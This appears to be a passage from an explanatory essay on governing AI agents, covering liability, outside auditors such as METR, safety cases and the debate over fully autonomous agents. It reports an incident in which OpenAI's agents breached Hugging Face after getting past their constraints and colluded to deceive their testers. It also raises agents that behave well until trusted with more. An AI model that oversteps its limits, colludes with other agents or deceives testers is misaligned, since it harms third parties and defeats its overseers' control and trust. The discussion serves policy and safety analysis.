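In the break-even example, L is the principal's own loss, but other people can lose too. Hugging Face bore part of the loss from OpenAI's agents, though it had not delegated anything to them. Suppose a harmful act has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the principal $5,000 and a stranger $1 million. The principal's average loss is $50, so a $200 job seems worth delegating, even though the average loss to everyone is $10,050.

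Liability corrects this by making the principal, or the company that built the agent, pay for harm to others. The agent has no money to lose, so liability doesn't deter it or directly prevent its errors or strategic behavior. But liability does give the people who can limit the agent's authority a reason to do so. It works less well when the damage exceeds what they own or can insure.

Liability is harder to assign when an agent passes work to a second agent, which passes some of it to a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in such a chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. They also suggest that agents put down a deposit before starting, which they lose if the work is bad. Both ideas need a person or company to be financially responsible for each agent, since an agent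 can't be liable in any useful sense without somebody's money to draw on.

### Outside auditors

A principal who can't inspect an agent may have to rely on someone who has seen more of it. METR's investigation shows how much an outsider can learn. Its three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and corrected the company's first public account of the motive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

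OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR said the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions. It now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

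AI companies have since promised more permanent access. In September 2026, Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most capable models. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The value of these promises will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish.

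Outside auditors may notice what a company has missed or would prefer not to report. But they can't read a goal in a model's weights any better than the developer can. They are more likely to find out whether the limits on an agent work, whether the company keeps proper records, and whether it acts on warnings. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May might have asked what the agents' messages meant.

A safety case gives evaluators something definite to evaluate. It is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. A safety case for an agent that nobody can inspect could argue that the agent can't lose more than a certain amount, whatever its goals are, and list the evidence for each limit. It couldn't rely on the agent having good goals. OpenAI's promise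 to resume training once it was confident in its safeguards leaves the judgment to OpenAI. If OpenAI published its reasons for confidence as a safety case, others could check them and object.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think that certain agents should have no authority because they shouldn't exist. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risk to people grows with the control they give up. They all worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They rank systems by what the model controls:

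- At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output.
- At the next, the model decides which of two paths the program takes.
- Above that, it chooses which functions to run and with what inputs.
- A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop.
- A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code of its own.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has benefits. An agent helping a blind person navigate a busy station staircase, for example, would be more useful if it needed less guidance. But errors build up when a system acts on its own earlier mistakes, and people who trust it too much give it more chances to do harm. Mitchell and colleagues object most to the highest level of autonomy, where a system could write code to override human control, and prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

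Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". On that definition, a coding agent such as Codex is only semi-autonomous when it runs in a secure sandbox. If that limit were dropped from the definition, developers would already be ignoring the advice not to build fully autonomous agents, since coding agents write and run code all day. The narrower definition seems better, because an agent that writes code on an isolated computer can do less damage than one that writes no code but controls a bank account.

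The Hugging Face breach supports their warning but also shows a difficulty with their remedy. OpenAI had set constraints, so its agents were nominally semi-autonomous. When they got past those constraints, they became closer to fully autonomous without anyone deciding that they should. A ban on building fully autonomous agents would therefore have to cover agents capable of escaping their limits, and that capability is much harder to establish in advance than a company's intentions.

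Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the danger is more familiar. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but which people still treated as technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor object to both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat AI as a separate species. Seeing AI as a normal technology, they argue, leads to quite different measures against accidents, misuse and misalignment. They want policy to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them.

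*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, describes this view as a worldview and cautions readers against adopting it just because GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, a single breach doesn't refute it. The SANS advice even fits it well, because known security measures would have prevented much of the damage. But 700 pieces of ordinary software do not agree among themselves to deceive their testers, and a company that expected only ordinary faults might not have looked for such collusion.

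Both sides have reason to want small permissions and good backups. They differ more over whether to expand an agent's permissions after it has done well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone lets it make important ones. Completing 3,000 jobs without a problem is a good reason to raise an agent's $100 limit if it makes only honest mistakes, but not if it might be behaving well until it is trusted with $100,000.
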